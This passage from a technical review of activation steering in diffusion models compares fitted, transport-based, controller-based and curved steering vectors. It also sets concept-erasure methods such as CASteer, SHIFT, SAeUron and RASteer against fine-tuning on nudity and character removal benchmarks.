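| FLUX.1 dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79% | 96% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59% | 112% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Solving visual puzzles | 61% | 90% |

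The share can exceed 100 percent because the fit matches the tuned model's output, not its score, and any remaining mismatch in output can raise or lower the score.

The comparison slightly understates how well averaging can work, because every vector in the table has a strength of 1, whereas people who use CAA try several strengths. Much of the shortfall came from the lengths of the averaged vectors. When Meral and colleagues rescaled them to the lengths of the fitted ones, the recovered share rose from 61 to 79 percent for human preference and from 22 to 58 percent for text rendering.

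The rest comes from direction, especially for text rendering. The researchers split the fitted vectors into a part along the average and a part at right angles to it. For text rendering, the right-angled part alone kept 96 percent of the fitted vectors' gain, while the part along the average kept 24 percent. For human preference, the part along the average kept more of the gain, 65 percent compared with 38 percent for the right-angled part.

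Different shifts can also work about equally well. In text rendering, a fit that started from zero gained almost as much as one that started from the average (0.317 and 0.324 points), although the two resulting sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33.

### Why the average can miss

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best constant shift in terms of distances between activations at one layer. But users care about the output, and the same shift may change the output a lot for one input and only a little for another.

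Suppose that one number in the activation ought to rise by 1 for the first input and by 3 for the second, and that the output is three times as sensitive to it on the second. The average shift is 2. The shift u that brings the outputs closest to their targets minimises

(1 − u)² + 9(3 − u)²

which gives u = 2.8. The squared error in the output is 10 with the average and 3.6 with the fitted shift. In a vector of thousands of numbers, the same weighting can change the direction as well as the length.

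Averaging also loses whatever differs from prompt to prompt. Meral and colleagues measured this by replacing the change tuning makes at each token with its average. The average closed 62.5 percent of the squared gap between the original and tuned models' predictions for human preference, but only 30.8 percent for text rendering, where each prompt asks for different words.

A fixed vector can still improve text rendering, because the later layers turn the same shift into different changes for different prompts. The researchers confirmed this by training only the vectors with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. The trained vectors achieved 104.6 percent of the fully tuned models' gain in text rendering and 103.6 percent of their gain in human preference. In a test with 25 raters, images made with these vectors beat the original model's in 62 to 65 percent of comparisons and roughly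 tied with the tuned models' images.

They also fitted a LoRA, a small set of extra weights whose effect depends on the input, with the same number of parameters as the vectors. It was not detectably better on any of the seven tuned models they tried. So averaging made the averaged vectors weak, and it mattered little that they were the same for every input.

This no longer held when the model had to learn something new. The researchers themselves fine-tuned FLUX.1 dev on ten generated pictures of each of six invented people. Fitted vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial likeness, compared with 81 to 91 percent for the LoRA of the same size. The pictures made with the vectors matched a person's general look but showed somebody else. The vectors also failed to reproduce the painted face of a toy cat.

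Fitting doesn't prevent unintended changes either, because the vectors reproduce everything the tuned model does. Tuning Stable Diffusion for human preference reduced the colour variation in its images to 55 percent of the original level and the variety among images from the same prompt to 52 percent. The fitted vectors reduced them to 54 and 52 percent.

### Two models are not two prompts

These results are only indirect evidence about CAA, because Meral and colleagues ran two networks on one prompt, whereas CAA runs one network on two prompts. When the second prompt in every pair adds the same thing, as in "a girl" and "a girl with a hat", the differences are likely to agree. Reinforcement learning for text rendering instead changes the model in whatever way helps it write thousands of different phrases. The lowest shares in the table, 12 and 22 percent, therefore probably understate how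 well averaging works for a concept like a hat.

The fit also needs target outputs, which a tuned model supplies for every prompt, but someone has to tune that model first. Sampling the tuned model, measuring the averages and fitting the vectors took 6 to 17 hours on one H100 graphics processor for each image model, while CASteer's vectors take minutes to compute.

One could apply the same objective to prompts by fitting a vector that makes the model respond to "a girl" as it does to "a girl with a hat". Meral and colleagues didn't try this, so the loss from averaging in CAA itself hasn't been measured.

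### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Two sets of activations can differ even when their means are the same. Suppose one number in the activation takes the values 1, 5 and 9 for ordinary pictures and 4, 5 and 6 for pictures in some style. The style keeps the number close to 5, but both sets have a mean of 5, so the mean difference is zero and CAA leaves the number unchanged at any strength.

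Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, address this with a method called Activation Transport. Its name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For single numbers the solution is simple: sort both sets and send the smallest to the smallest, the next to the next, and so on. To keep the rule cheap, they replace this matching with a scale ω and a shift β for each number in the activation,

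T(a) = ωa + β

and choose the pair that minimises the squared distance between the mapped source values and their sorted partners. If ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values with their means m_a and m_b subtracted, the minimum is at

ω = Σ ãb̃ / Σ ã², β = m_b − ωm_a

In the example, ã is (−4, 0, 4) and b̃ is (−1, 0, 1), so ω = 8/32 = 0.25 and β = 3.75. The map sends 1, 5 and 9 to 4, 5 and 6.

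If the style also raised the values, to 7, 8 and 9, CAA at a strength of 1 would add 3 to each value and give 4, 8 and 12. The mean is right, but 4 is well below the target range and 12 is above it. With ω = 0.25 and β = 6.75, Activation Transport gives 7, 8 and 9.

CAA is the special case with ω = 1, which is right when both sets have the same spread. In practice the spreads often differ. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the standard deviations for toxic and harmless sentences in Gemma 2 2B and found they did not match.

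The strength λ runs from 0 to 1 and blends the old value with the mapped one:

T_λ(a) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

The scale of λ has a clear meaning because at λ = 1 the source values should look like target values. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with CAA's multiplier, which has no fixed limit. But the limit on λ is a convention that CAA users could adopt too, since when ω = 1 the formula becomes a + λ(m_b − m_a), which is CAA with a strength between 0 and 1.

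The map transforms each number separately, so it doesn't account for how numbers vary together. If two numbers are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in the source and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the target, each number takes the same values in both sets, and the map changes nothing. The map also doesn't determine whether an activation should change at all. When removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues change only values within the range of the source examples, which is a crude way to decide when to intervene.

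### Training the layers together

Activation Transport computes its maps in order, each with the earlier ones already applied, to avoid making the same correction twice. LinEAS, a later method from Rodríguez and colleagues, also scales and shifts each number in the activations but trains all the maps at once.

For each number in a layer's activations, LinEAS sorts the steered source values and the target values, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. In the first example above, this distance is ((1 − 4)² + (5 − 5)² + (9 − 6)²)/3 = 6 before steering and 0 after. Gradient descent reduces the total over all numbers and layers, so an early layer's map can change to suit a later one. The method doesn't need matching pairs of source and target examples. For the toxicity tests, Rodríguez and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

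An optional penalty pulls each scale towards 1 and each shift towards 0, so that most numbers in the activation are left unsteered. With this penalty, the method reportedly gives better results than inference-time intervention and Activation Transport while changing 100 to 1,000 times fewer numbers.

On Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS without this penalty cut toxicity by a factor of 5.5. It matched or beat a model that Rodríguez and colleagues had tuned by reinforcement learning against the same classifier that scored the test. On images, as an earlier section reported, ten people preferred LinEAS's styles to Activation Transport's by a wide margin. Both methods use a scale and a shift, so that preference is evidence for joint training, not for matching spreads.

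One can also train a gate along with the maps, but the maps' objective does not reward closing it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that the gate settled near 1 everywhere until they added a penalty for moving activations that should not change.

### Borrowing from control engineering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers of a network as steps in time. At layer k, the error r(k) is the mean difference between the target examples and the source examples. Steering by the mean difference then resembles a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error and typically settles a little short of its goal. Engineers fix this by adding two terms, one for the accumulated past error and one for how fast the error is changing. The steering vector becomes

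u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d · [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

If the errors in three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1 and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third layer's shift is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55 instead of 1. The middle term increases the shift where earlier layers left an error, and the last term keeps it from overshooting.

The feedback comes from the training examples, not from the image being generated. Once a user has computed the vectors, they stay fixed, as CAA's do.

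For images, Nguyen and colleagues added cyberpunk or steampunk style words to 2,048 COCO captions and steered the normalisation layers of FLUX.1 schnell. They tested strengths from 0 to 1 on 512 other captions. Between 0.4 and 0.8, a CLIP classifier recognised the style more often with the controller than with mean differences computed layer by layer in order, but the images matched their original captions slightly less well. A longer vector would produce both effects, and the accumulated error usually makes the vector longer, so the test doesn't show that the controller gives a better trade-off. To show that, one would have to compare how well the images match their captions when both methods produce the same amount of style.

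Their tests on language models cover more methods. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| CAA | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| Shift only, each layer separately | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| Scale and shift, each layer separately | 0.95 | 1.87 |
| Shift only, layers in order | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Scale and shift, layers in order | 1.00 | 1.68 |
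| Controller, layers in order | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Matching the spread brought no consistent benefit here. When the vectors were computed layer by layer, in order, the plain shift did better than the scale and shift on both models. Computing them in order improved the plain shift more than adding the scale did. The controller's result was lower still, but the standard deviations range from 0.2 to 0.5, so results in neighbouring rows overlap. On Gemma the controller also did slightly more damage than the in-order plain shift, with an MMLU score of 51.3 against 51.8, but on Llama its score was slightly higher.

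### Steering two layers of a music model

The choice of layers may matter more than the formula for the vector. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) compares CAA with other methods on ACE-Step, a diffusion transformer that makes music from text. It computes the CAA vectors from cross-attention outputs, much as CASteer does, but averages over moments in time instead of image patches.

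The first step was to find the layers that control musical concepts. The model generates a piece from a prompt asking for, say, a male voice, while one cross-attention layer takes its text keys and values from a prompt asking for a female voice. If the result has a female voice, that layer controls the concept. In ACE-Step, the same two of the 24 layers had most of the control over vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genres.

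They then steered nine concepts at many strengths. For each method, they plotted how well the music matched the concept against how much of the original piece remained, and measured the area under the curve. This avoids the problem in the Van Gogh comparison, where the methods differed mainly in how strongly they intervened.

| Method | All layers | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.075 | 0.104 |
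| AUSteer | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| Sparse autoencoder | – | 0.118 |

AUSteer keeps only the numbers in the activation that change in a consistent direction from pair to pair, regardless of how much they change. A steering vector can also be built with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large learned set. The vector is the sum of the directions most specific to the concept.

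Restricting CAA to two layers raised its score by 39 percent. The best method that worked on prompts, weights or noise predictions scored 0.086. The sparse autoencoder scored highest, but each score is uncertain by nearly 0.02, and 32 listeners ranked the methods in a different order. The listeners rated whether each method had added the concept without breaking the original piece, and gave CAA on two layers 3.32 out of 5, AUSteer 3.24 and the sparse autoencoder 3.22. When they compared CAA on two layers with CAA on all layers, they preferred two layers in 47 percent of comparisons and all layers in 15 percent.

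When Staniszewski and colleagues added the vectors for two or three concepts together, CAA also did better applied to two layers than to all layers, in each of nine combinations. For piano and violin, the score was 0.094 with two layers and 0.048 with all.

This result may not hold for image generators. Staniszewski and colleagues cite studies in which different layers correspond to different kinds of concept, and Gaintseva and colleagues saw almost no effect from steering one cross-attention layer.

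### Do visual concepts lie on straight lines?

All the fixed vectors so far move an activation along one line. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's own activations follow such a line. They described each concept with five ordered words or phrases, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. They generated all five images from the same starting noise and the same prompt, apart from that phrase, and recorded what block 18 of FLUX.1 schnell added to the image patches.

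The average activations for the five phrases did not lie in order along a straight line, as would be expected if hair curliness were a straight direction. The researchers drew a line between the two extremes and measured how far each intermediate stage lay from it, using a ratio ρ that is 0 on the line and 1 at right angles to it. For every concept, ρ was above 0.4 at all three intermediate stages, and typically above 0.7.

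Butt and colleagues conclude from this that at most 30 percent of the movement towards an intermediate stage lies along the line. That limit seems too low. If ρ compares lengths, as they describe it, then by Pythagoras a stage with ρ = 0.7 has √(1 − 0.49), or 71 percent, of its movement along the line. The movement is still well off the line, at an angle of about 45 degrees.

Five different phrases would rarely give five points on a line in a space of 3,072 dimensions, however the model represents the concept. Some of the sequences could hardly be straight, such as the one that runs from the blue hour before dawn through midday to night, which is dark at both ends and bright in the middle. Another has a chrysalis between a caterpillar and a butterfly, though it isn't a half-and-half mix of the two. The geometry therefore shows that a line misses the intermediate stages, but only steering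 can show how much this affects the pictures.

A few patches can distort an average over all of them. In the same recordings, a few patches in each image had activations 120 to 160 times as long as the median. When the researchers deleted what block 18 added at those patches, the picture looked the same. If half a percent of patches have activations 140 times as long as the rest, they contribute about 40 percent of the total length. Butt and colleagues left out the longest 1 percent before fitting. A plain mean difference includes them, so it is safe only if they cancel between the two prompts.

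### Steering along a curve

Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. An encoder e converts an activation x into one number, z = e(x), which marks its position along the concept. A second function γ converts a position back into a point in activation space. To steer by an amount α, the program moves along the curve and adds the difference:

x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Training fits both functions to the differences between all pairs of stages from the same starting noise, and penalizes positions that come out in the wrong order. The functions are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which here means that each number in the activation is a separately learned smooth function of z.

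Suppose that the curve is γ(z) = (z, z²) and the concept runs from z = 0 to z = 2. Moving along the curve from z = 0 to z = 1 adds (1, 1), and moving from z = 1 to z = 2 adds (1, 3). The straight shift between the ends is (2, 4). Half of it leads to (1, 2), but the point on the curve at z = 1 is (1, 1). Both routes end at (2, 4). If γ is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, then increasing z by α adds αw from any starting point, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

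Butt and colleagues compared the curve with a straight direction computed from the same examples, choosing the best strength for each stage. Directional CLIP is the cosine similarity between the change in the image and the change in the text. The FID compares steered images with images the model makes from a prompt that describes the stage directly, so lower is better.

| Model and examples | Directional CLIP, line | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
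|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, one step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, four steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, fitted to the first three stages only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

The curve was fitted once, on one-step activations, and used unchanged for four-step generation and on FLUX.1 dev. It also changed the pictures less overall than the straight line did, with an LPIPS of 0.228 instead of 0.243 in one-step generation. In the sample images, the straight line keeps the hair straight as the strength rises and then suddenly curls it, while the curve passes through wavy hair first. A curve fitted only as far as wavy hair still produced curly and coily hair at higher strengths, where the straight line produced visible faults.

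Curvature probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If it did, the curve's lead should be largest at the intermediate stages and small at the last stage, which a straight line can reach. But across ten concepts on one-step FLUX.1 schnell, the lead is larger at the last stage than at the middle one. Directional CLIP averages 0.080 for the line and 0.136 for the curve at the middle stage, and 0.166 and 0.258 at the last. For the butterfly, the line scores only 0.012 at the last stage, so it barely moved the picture in the right direction.

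The straight direction may have been poorly chosen. On hair curliness, the most curved concept, a straight line accounts for 75 percent of the variation along the learned curve, so a well-chosen line should have predicted the real changes better than this one did. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the real changes, against 0.88 for the curve. KANSteer also bases each patch's shift on that patch's current activation, which may help for the same reasons as CASteer's projection, even where the path is nearly straight. The curve is itself a rough description, leaving 47 percent of the variation in the real changes unexplained, compared with 62 percent for the line.

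A straight shift can still connect two stages, whatever path the stages in between follow. Adding the mean difference between the activations for "straight" and "coily" hair moves the average of one exactly onto the average of the other. Someone who wants to remove Snoopy or add a hat needs only the two ends. Problems arise when a user adjusts the steering strength to reach intermediate stages, because half the vector that makes a person old need not make the person middle-aged. A simple remedy would be to compute a separate mean difference for each stage, from pairs such as "teenage" and "middle-aged". Butt and colleagues did not include this in their comparison, so it isn't clear how much a curve improves on a few well-chosen straight shifts.

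## How does it compare with other ways of removing or controlling a concept?

Contrastive steering removes nudity from generated images more completely than most rival methods, and its vectors take minutes to compute. But it changes ordinary pictures about as much as some fine-tuning does, and when the concept removed is a named character such as Snoopy, some fine-tuned models damage them less. Most of these comparisons come from teams testing their own method. One rival team tested CASteer and seven older methods with the same program. CASteer still did best of the eight, but the sparse-autoencoder method SAeUron did far worse than CASteer's developers had reported.

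### The main alternatives

Fine-tuning trains the model further until it stops drawing the concept. ESD, a common baseline, uses classifier-free guidance in reverse to make training targets that point away from the concept.

A closed-form weight edit needs no training. UCE solves a least-squares problem to find new cross-attention weights that redirect the concept's words and preserve the effect of a list of other words. RECE repeats the edit for text vectors that still bring the concept back.

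Prompting changes only the text. An operator can add words to each prompt or supply a negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid through guidance. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) also uses guidance to avoid unsafe content. These methods take almost no preparation, but negative prompts and SLD don't suit a model such as FLUX.1 schnell, which runs without guidance.

Some methods train a small module that changes the network's activations as it runs, without changing the network's original weights. SPM and Receler use such modules to remove concepts, and SteeringDiffusion, described below, uses one to control style.

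Sparse autoencoders, which Staniszewski and colleagues used to steer a music model, also work on image models. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied them to SDXL Turbo. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used them to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion. They score each feature i, one of the directions the autoencoder has learned, by

score = m_i(concept) / Σ m_j(concept) − m_i(others) / Σ m_j(others)

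where m_i is the feature's average activation on images with or without the concept, and each sum runs over all features. A feature that supplies 6 percent of the total activation on butterfly images and 0.1 percent on other images scores 0.059. During generation, the program looks for patches where a high-scoring feature is more active than usual. It multiplies the feature's activation there by a negative number, then converts the features back into an ordinary activation. This reverses the feature's contribution, much as CASteer's reflection reverses the projection onto its steering vector.

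With CASteer, the user names a concept and then computes a direction for it, whereas with SAeUron the user has to find the concept among directions that an autoencoder learned without labels. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that training without labels can spread one concept over several features, so that removing it takes more work.

### Nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4

The counts of exposed body parts in earlier sections come from I2P, the usual test of nudity removal, in which a program called NudeNet checks one image for each of 4,703 prompts. Researchers also report FID against photographs and CLIP score for ordinary captions. Most published results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that researchers still use to compare their results with older ones.

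The table shows some of Gaintseva and colleagues' results. The third column is the sum of their counts for breasts and genitals.

| Method | All body parts | Breasts and genitals | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 646 | 260 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| SLD | 212 | 69 | 16.34 | 30.90 |
| UCE | 182 | 55 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 28 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| Receler | 115 | 35 | 15.32 | 30.49 |
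| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 17.18 | 28.14 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 5 | 14.37 | 30.89 |
| CASteer, unclipped | 12 | 6 | 13.28 | 30.69 |
| CASteer, clipped | 7 | 5 | 13.02 | 31.09 |

CASteer has the lowest total number of detected body parts, but more than half of the 646 detections for the unedited model are feet, bellies and armpits. CASteer and SAeUron each leave 5 detections of breasts or genitals. SAeUron's total is 11 higher than CASteer's, and armpits account for 7 of those 11. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the model against adversarial prompts, leaves only 2 detections of breasts or genitals, but its images match ordinary captions noticeably less well.

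The count also doesn't measure what the model draws instead. A clothed person and an empty room both count as zero, and the quality scores don't show this either because they come from other prompts. CASteer's better FID doesn't mean that ordinary pictures stayed the same, because it was measured against photographs.

CASteer also works on newer models. Its clipped version reduced the nudity count from 282 to 26 on SDXL and from 91 to 2 on Sana, but Gaintseva and colleagues did not run other methods in those tests.

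### Other harmful content

I2P also covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. To suppress all seven at once, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for the separate concepts. The Q16 classifier judged 48.9 percent of the unedited images inappropriate. The rate was 25.58 percent with clipped CASteer, 27.0 percent with Receler and 28.94 percent with unclipped CASteer.

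CASteer's lead over Receler is small, about 67 images out of 4,703, and it depends on clipping. Receler did better in four of the seven categories. CASteer's lead comes mostly from sexual content (20.7 percent against Receler's 29.4) and illegal activity (17.6 against 21.3). SLD suppressed hate better than both, with 22.5 percent against 29.0 for CASteer and 28.6 for Receler.

On FLUX.1 schnell, Konovalova and colleagues added a separate vector for each of the seven categories, each with its own gate. This reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40.6 to 14.0 percent, while EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method made for this kind of model, reduced it only to 33.7 percent. On FLUX.1 dev, the share fell from 38.4 to 15.4 percent with SHIFT and to 29.2 percent with EraseAnything. These leads are much larger than CASteer's, but they are over only one other method. On dev, SHIFT also lowered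 the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 30.9 to 28.6, while EraseAnything lowered it only to 30.5.

### Nudity in FLUX.1

The nudity results for the two FLUX.1 models show how much depends on how well the rival methods have been set up.

| Method | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 612 | 605 |
| ESD | 426 | 506 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 199 |
| UCE | 364 | 173 |
| Concept ablation | 342 | 344 |
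| SHIFT | 105 | 152 |

On schnell, SHIFT leaves fewer than a third as many detections as concept ablation, the best fine-tuning method. On dev, it is only slightly ahead of UCE, which needs no training. The gap is smaller on dev mainly because UCE and EraseAnything leave about half as many detections there as on schnell, though SHIFT also does somewhat worse.

Konovalova and colleagues took the rival methods' results on dev from the EraseAnything paper, whose developers had a strong incentive to make their own method work well on that model. For schnell, they ran the rivals themselves using public configurations. They acknowledge that several of these methods target older models and come without recommended settings for FLUX. Methods such as ESD also rely on negative guidance during training, which is poorly suited to a distilled model like schnell. Steering's large lead on schnell is therefore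 good evidence that it is easier to apply to a distilled model, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-adapted rival.

One clear advantage of steering is that it also works on prompts that don't name the concept. Konovalova and colleagues searched the 4,703 prompts for 133 words and phrases and found that only 72 refer to nudity explicitly. A method that relies on the concept's name will miss most of the others. On FLUX.1 dev, SHIFT cut detections by an estimated 90 percent on the explicit prompts and 73 percent on the rest.

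### A re-run by a rival team

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested CASteer and seven older methods in one program on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using official code or released weights with default settings. Their own method, also called RASteer, modifies CASteer, so they had no obvious reason to make CASteer look better than the older methods. The last column compares pictures made from ordinary captions with the unedited model's pictures for the same captions.

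| Method | Detections, Gaintseva and colleagues | Detections, Wu and colleagues | LPIPS, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 646 | 612 | – |
| SPM | – | 608 | 0.022 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 372 | 0.359 |
| ESD-x | 312 | 274 | 0.330 |
| UCE | 182 | 130 | 0.618 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 113 | 0.436 |
| MACE | 109 | 100 | 0.474 |
| RECE | 66 | 83 | 0.380 |
| CASteer | 7 | 24 | 0.351 |
| RASteer | – | 13 | 0.304 |

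The two sets of counts broadly agree for the fine-tuned models and the weight edits. CASteer leaves more than three times as many detections as its developers reported, but still far fewer than any of the older methods does.

SAeUron has 18 detections in one result and 372 in the other. The use of default settings may explain the gap, because SAeUron has two settings that can need adjusting for each concept. Its results also depend on the autoencoder's training data, and Cywiński and Deja found that it removes concepts less accurately when they are missing from that data. Until someone explains the gap, neither number is a safe basis for ranking SAeUron against CASteer.

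CASteer changed ordinary pictures by an LPIPS of 0.351, slightly more than ESD-x and less than ESD-u, MACE and UCE. So its advantage on this benchmark is removing more nudity while changing ordinary pictures by a similar amount. SPM barely changed ordinary pictures, but it also removed very little nudity.

CASteer also changes concepts it isn't meant to, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to directions those concepts share with the target. In their tests, CASteer's gate opened on 65 percent of the activations from concepts it should have left alone and missed 21 percent of the activations from the target. Using it to remove the character Sonic also turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

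RASteer therefore also computes vectors for a list of concepts to keep, and removes part of what they share with the target from the steering vector. Suppose the target's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the concepts to keep vary only along (0, 1). The overlap o is 0.6² = 0.36. RASteer removes a share 1 − o = 0.64 of the second number, which leaves (0.8, 0.216), and then rescales the vector to length 1. Removing the entire shared part would protect the other concepts better, but in the tests it also weakened the removal of the target.

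When the two methods were used to remove Snoopy, a CLIP classifier still recognised him in 10.8 percent of RASteer's images and 35.0 percent of CASteer's. RASteer also changed images of Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 82 between edited and unedited images, compared with 180 for CASteer. But Mickey Mouse was on RASteer's list of concepts to keep, so this result is only weak evidence of how well it preserves unlisted characters.

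### Named characters

Fine-tuning does better when the prompts name the concept. In Gaintseva and colleagues' Snoopy test, the fine-tuning method DoCo removed Snoopy about as well as clipped CASteer (CLIP scores of 49.1 and 48.5) and changed images of other subjects far less. With DoCo, the FID between edited and unedited images was 31 for Mickey Mouse and 6 for legislators, compared with 90 and 37 with CASteer.

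Weaker steering does less damage to other concepts but removes the target concept less completely. According to *MidSteer* (2026), halving CASteer's β from 2 to 1 when removing Snoopy from SDXL lowered the FID for Mickey Mouse from 91 to 55, but raised the CLIP score for Snoopy from 47.0 to 55.8.

DoCo fails when prompts do not name the concept. On I2P it left 906 detections, more than the unedited model produced. Both DoCo and SPM also often drew Mickey Mouse when the prompt was "a mouse from Disneyland". In a user study with similar indirect prompts, people made 185 comparisons between CASteer and SPM. They judged that CASteer had removed Mickey Mouse better in 84 percent of them and SPM in 2 percent. In the rest, they thought both had removed him completely.

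The better choice depends on the prompts. A fine-tuned model like DoCo suits a company that wants to block one character by name and keep everything else intact, while steering is more useful when users can describe the concept in many ways.

### Time, memory and storage

CASteer's vectors for SDXL take 7 minutes to compute from 50 prompt pairs and 28 minutes from the 210 pairs used for nudity. SHIFT takes 8 minutes with 20 pairs and 16 minutes with 135, and fitting the classifiers for its gate takes more than half of the 8 minutes. Konovalova and colleagues compare SHIFT's times with 48 minutes for EraseAnything, but they took that figure from elsewhere, so the hardware may differ. SHIFT stores 243 megabytes per concept, of which 57 are steering vectors.

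These savings are modest for a single concept but larger for a provider who has to block dozens. Fine-tuning usually produces a separate model for each concept or combination of concepts, whereas a provider can switch steering vectors on and off for each request.

SAeUron needs most of its computing resources at the start. Cywiński and Deja collected activations for 81,600 prompts over 50 denoising steps. At 256 patches per image, that makes about a billion vectors for each block, or roughly 2.7 terabytes if they kept them all. Once trained, the autoencoder takes up 0.2 gigabytes, covers many concepts and slows generation by 10 percent. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, SAeUron needed 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5.1 for UCE and 17.8 for ESD.

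SAeUron also did well on that benchmark. For styles, it averaged 97.9 percent across removing the style and preserving everything else, compared with 91.2 for ESD. For objects it scored 83.7, behind the 94.3 of a fine-tuning method called SalUn. However, SAeUron's training prompts named the benchmark's own styles and objects. Cywiński and Deja did not test CASteer, so the benchmark results can't resolve the disagreement over nudity.

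### Folding steering into the weights

As an earlier section mentioned, a developer can build unclipped CASteer into the weights of SDXL and Sana, so that it runs at no extra cost. In these models, a cross-attention layer ends by multiplying a vector h by a weight matrix W, with no constant added and no further function applied. CASteer then multiplies the result by I − βssᵀ. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

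(I − βssᵀ)(Wh) = [(I − βssᵀ)W]h

so the developer can compute the matrix in square brackets once and store it in place of W. Suppose s = (1, 0), β = 2, h = (1, 1), and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then Wh = (3, 3), and steering turns this into (−3, 3). The new matrix has the rows (−2, −1) and (0, 3), and multiplying h by it gives (−3, 3) directly.

No single matrix can reproduce clipping. Folding also requires a single vector per layer, because the model uses the same weights at every denoising step. The count of 7 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was obtained with both clipping and a separate vector for each step, so a folded version would not reproduce it.

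Removing clipping raises the nudity count at β = 2 only from 26 to 27 on SDXL, but from 2 to 9 on Sana. At β = 4, the count on Sana is 21 without clipping and still 2 with it. Unclipped steering turns negative projections positive, and at β = 4 it also triples their size. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that this adds nudity to some patches.

A steering vector folded into the weights is effectively a closed-form weight edit, like UCE's but with a different rule for choosing the new matrix. It is also less convenient than ordinary steering, because switching it off means restoring the old weights.

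Steering applied while the model runs leaves the concept in the weights, so it suits a hosted service, where the provider runs the model and users only send prompts. It offers little protection when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model can choose not to steer it. For this reason, Konovalova and colleagues present SHIFT as a complement to methods that change the weights. Those methods don't guarantee removal either. Cywiński and Deja point to evidence that many of them hide a concept without deleting it.

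### Control by degree

People who make images often want a slider, a control that gradually adjusts an attribute such as how old a face looks or how strongly a picture resembles a woodblock print. Any steering vector provides one, because the user can vary its strength, but the images don't always change evenly. When Butt and colleagues shifted activations in a straight line, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled as the strength increased. Ekin and Gandelsman needed about 14 trial images per prompt to find strengths that changed the image in even steps.

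Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, train a small module to act as a slider for artistic style. From each prompt, the module computes a short code v, typically 16 numbers, and uses it to change the normalised activations h̃ in the later layers of a U-Net by

s · f(t) · [a(v) ⊙ h̃ + b(v)]

Here s is the slider, and f(t) is a schedule that keeps the change small in the early denoising steps, when the layout forms. The functions a and b are learned, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. At s = 0 the model behaves exactly as before. If a were zero and b were the same for every prompt, this would be ordinary steering with a fixed vector, limited to the later steps.

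Training takes about 20 minutes on roughly 250 example images of a style, and the module adds 0.1 percent to the U-Net's parameters. A slightly larger version slowed generation by about 8 percent. In tests on four styles, every increase in s made the images more like the style and less like the originals, but equal increases did not have equal effects. For Art Nouveau, raising s from 0.5 to 1.0 added 0.012 to the style score, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 added 0.021.

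Wu and Summa compared the module with a LoRA of similar size trained on the same images. Users can adjust the strength of both. When both methods kept images equally close to the originals (a similarity of 0.93), the module's style score was 0.024 and the LoRA's was 0.017. They also report an 80 percent advantage for the module at a higher strength, but at that strength the module changed the images slightly more than the LoRA did. Raising the LoRA to its highest setting lowered its style score.

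The method closest to CAA in their tests used a single fixed direction, extracted from the changes made by the trained module. It achieved about 69 percent of the module's style score at the same similarity to the originals. This suggests that adapting the change to the prompt helps, but the direction was not a mean difference like CAA's, so the module's advantage over CAA itself is unknown. Part of the smoothness also comes from the schedule. Without it, strong settings disrupted the content and the style score no longer rose steadily. A CAA user could adopt the same schedule without training anything.

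Wu and Summa tested only styles, used no human raters and did not try removing concepts. Their module also needs example pictures of the style, whereas contrast pairs need only prompts.
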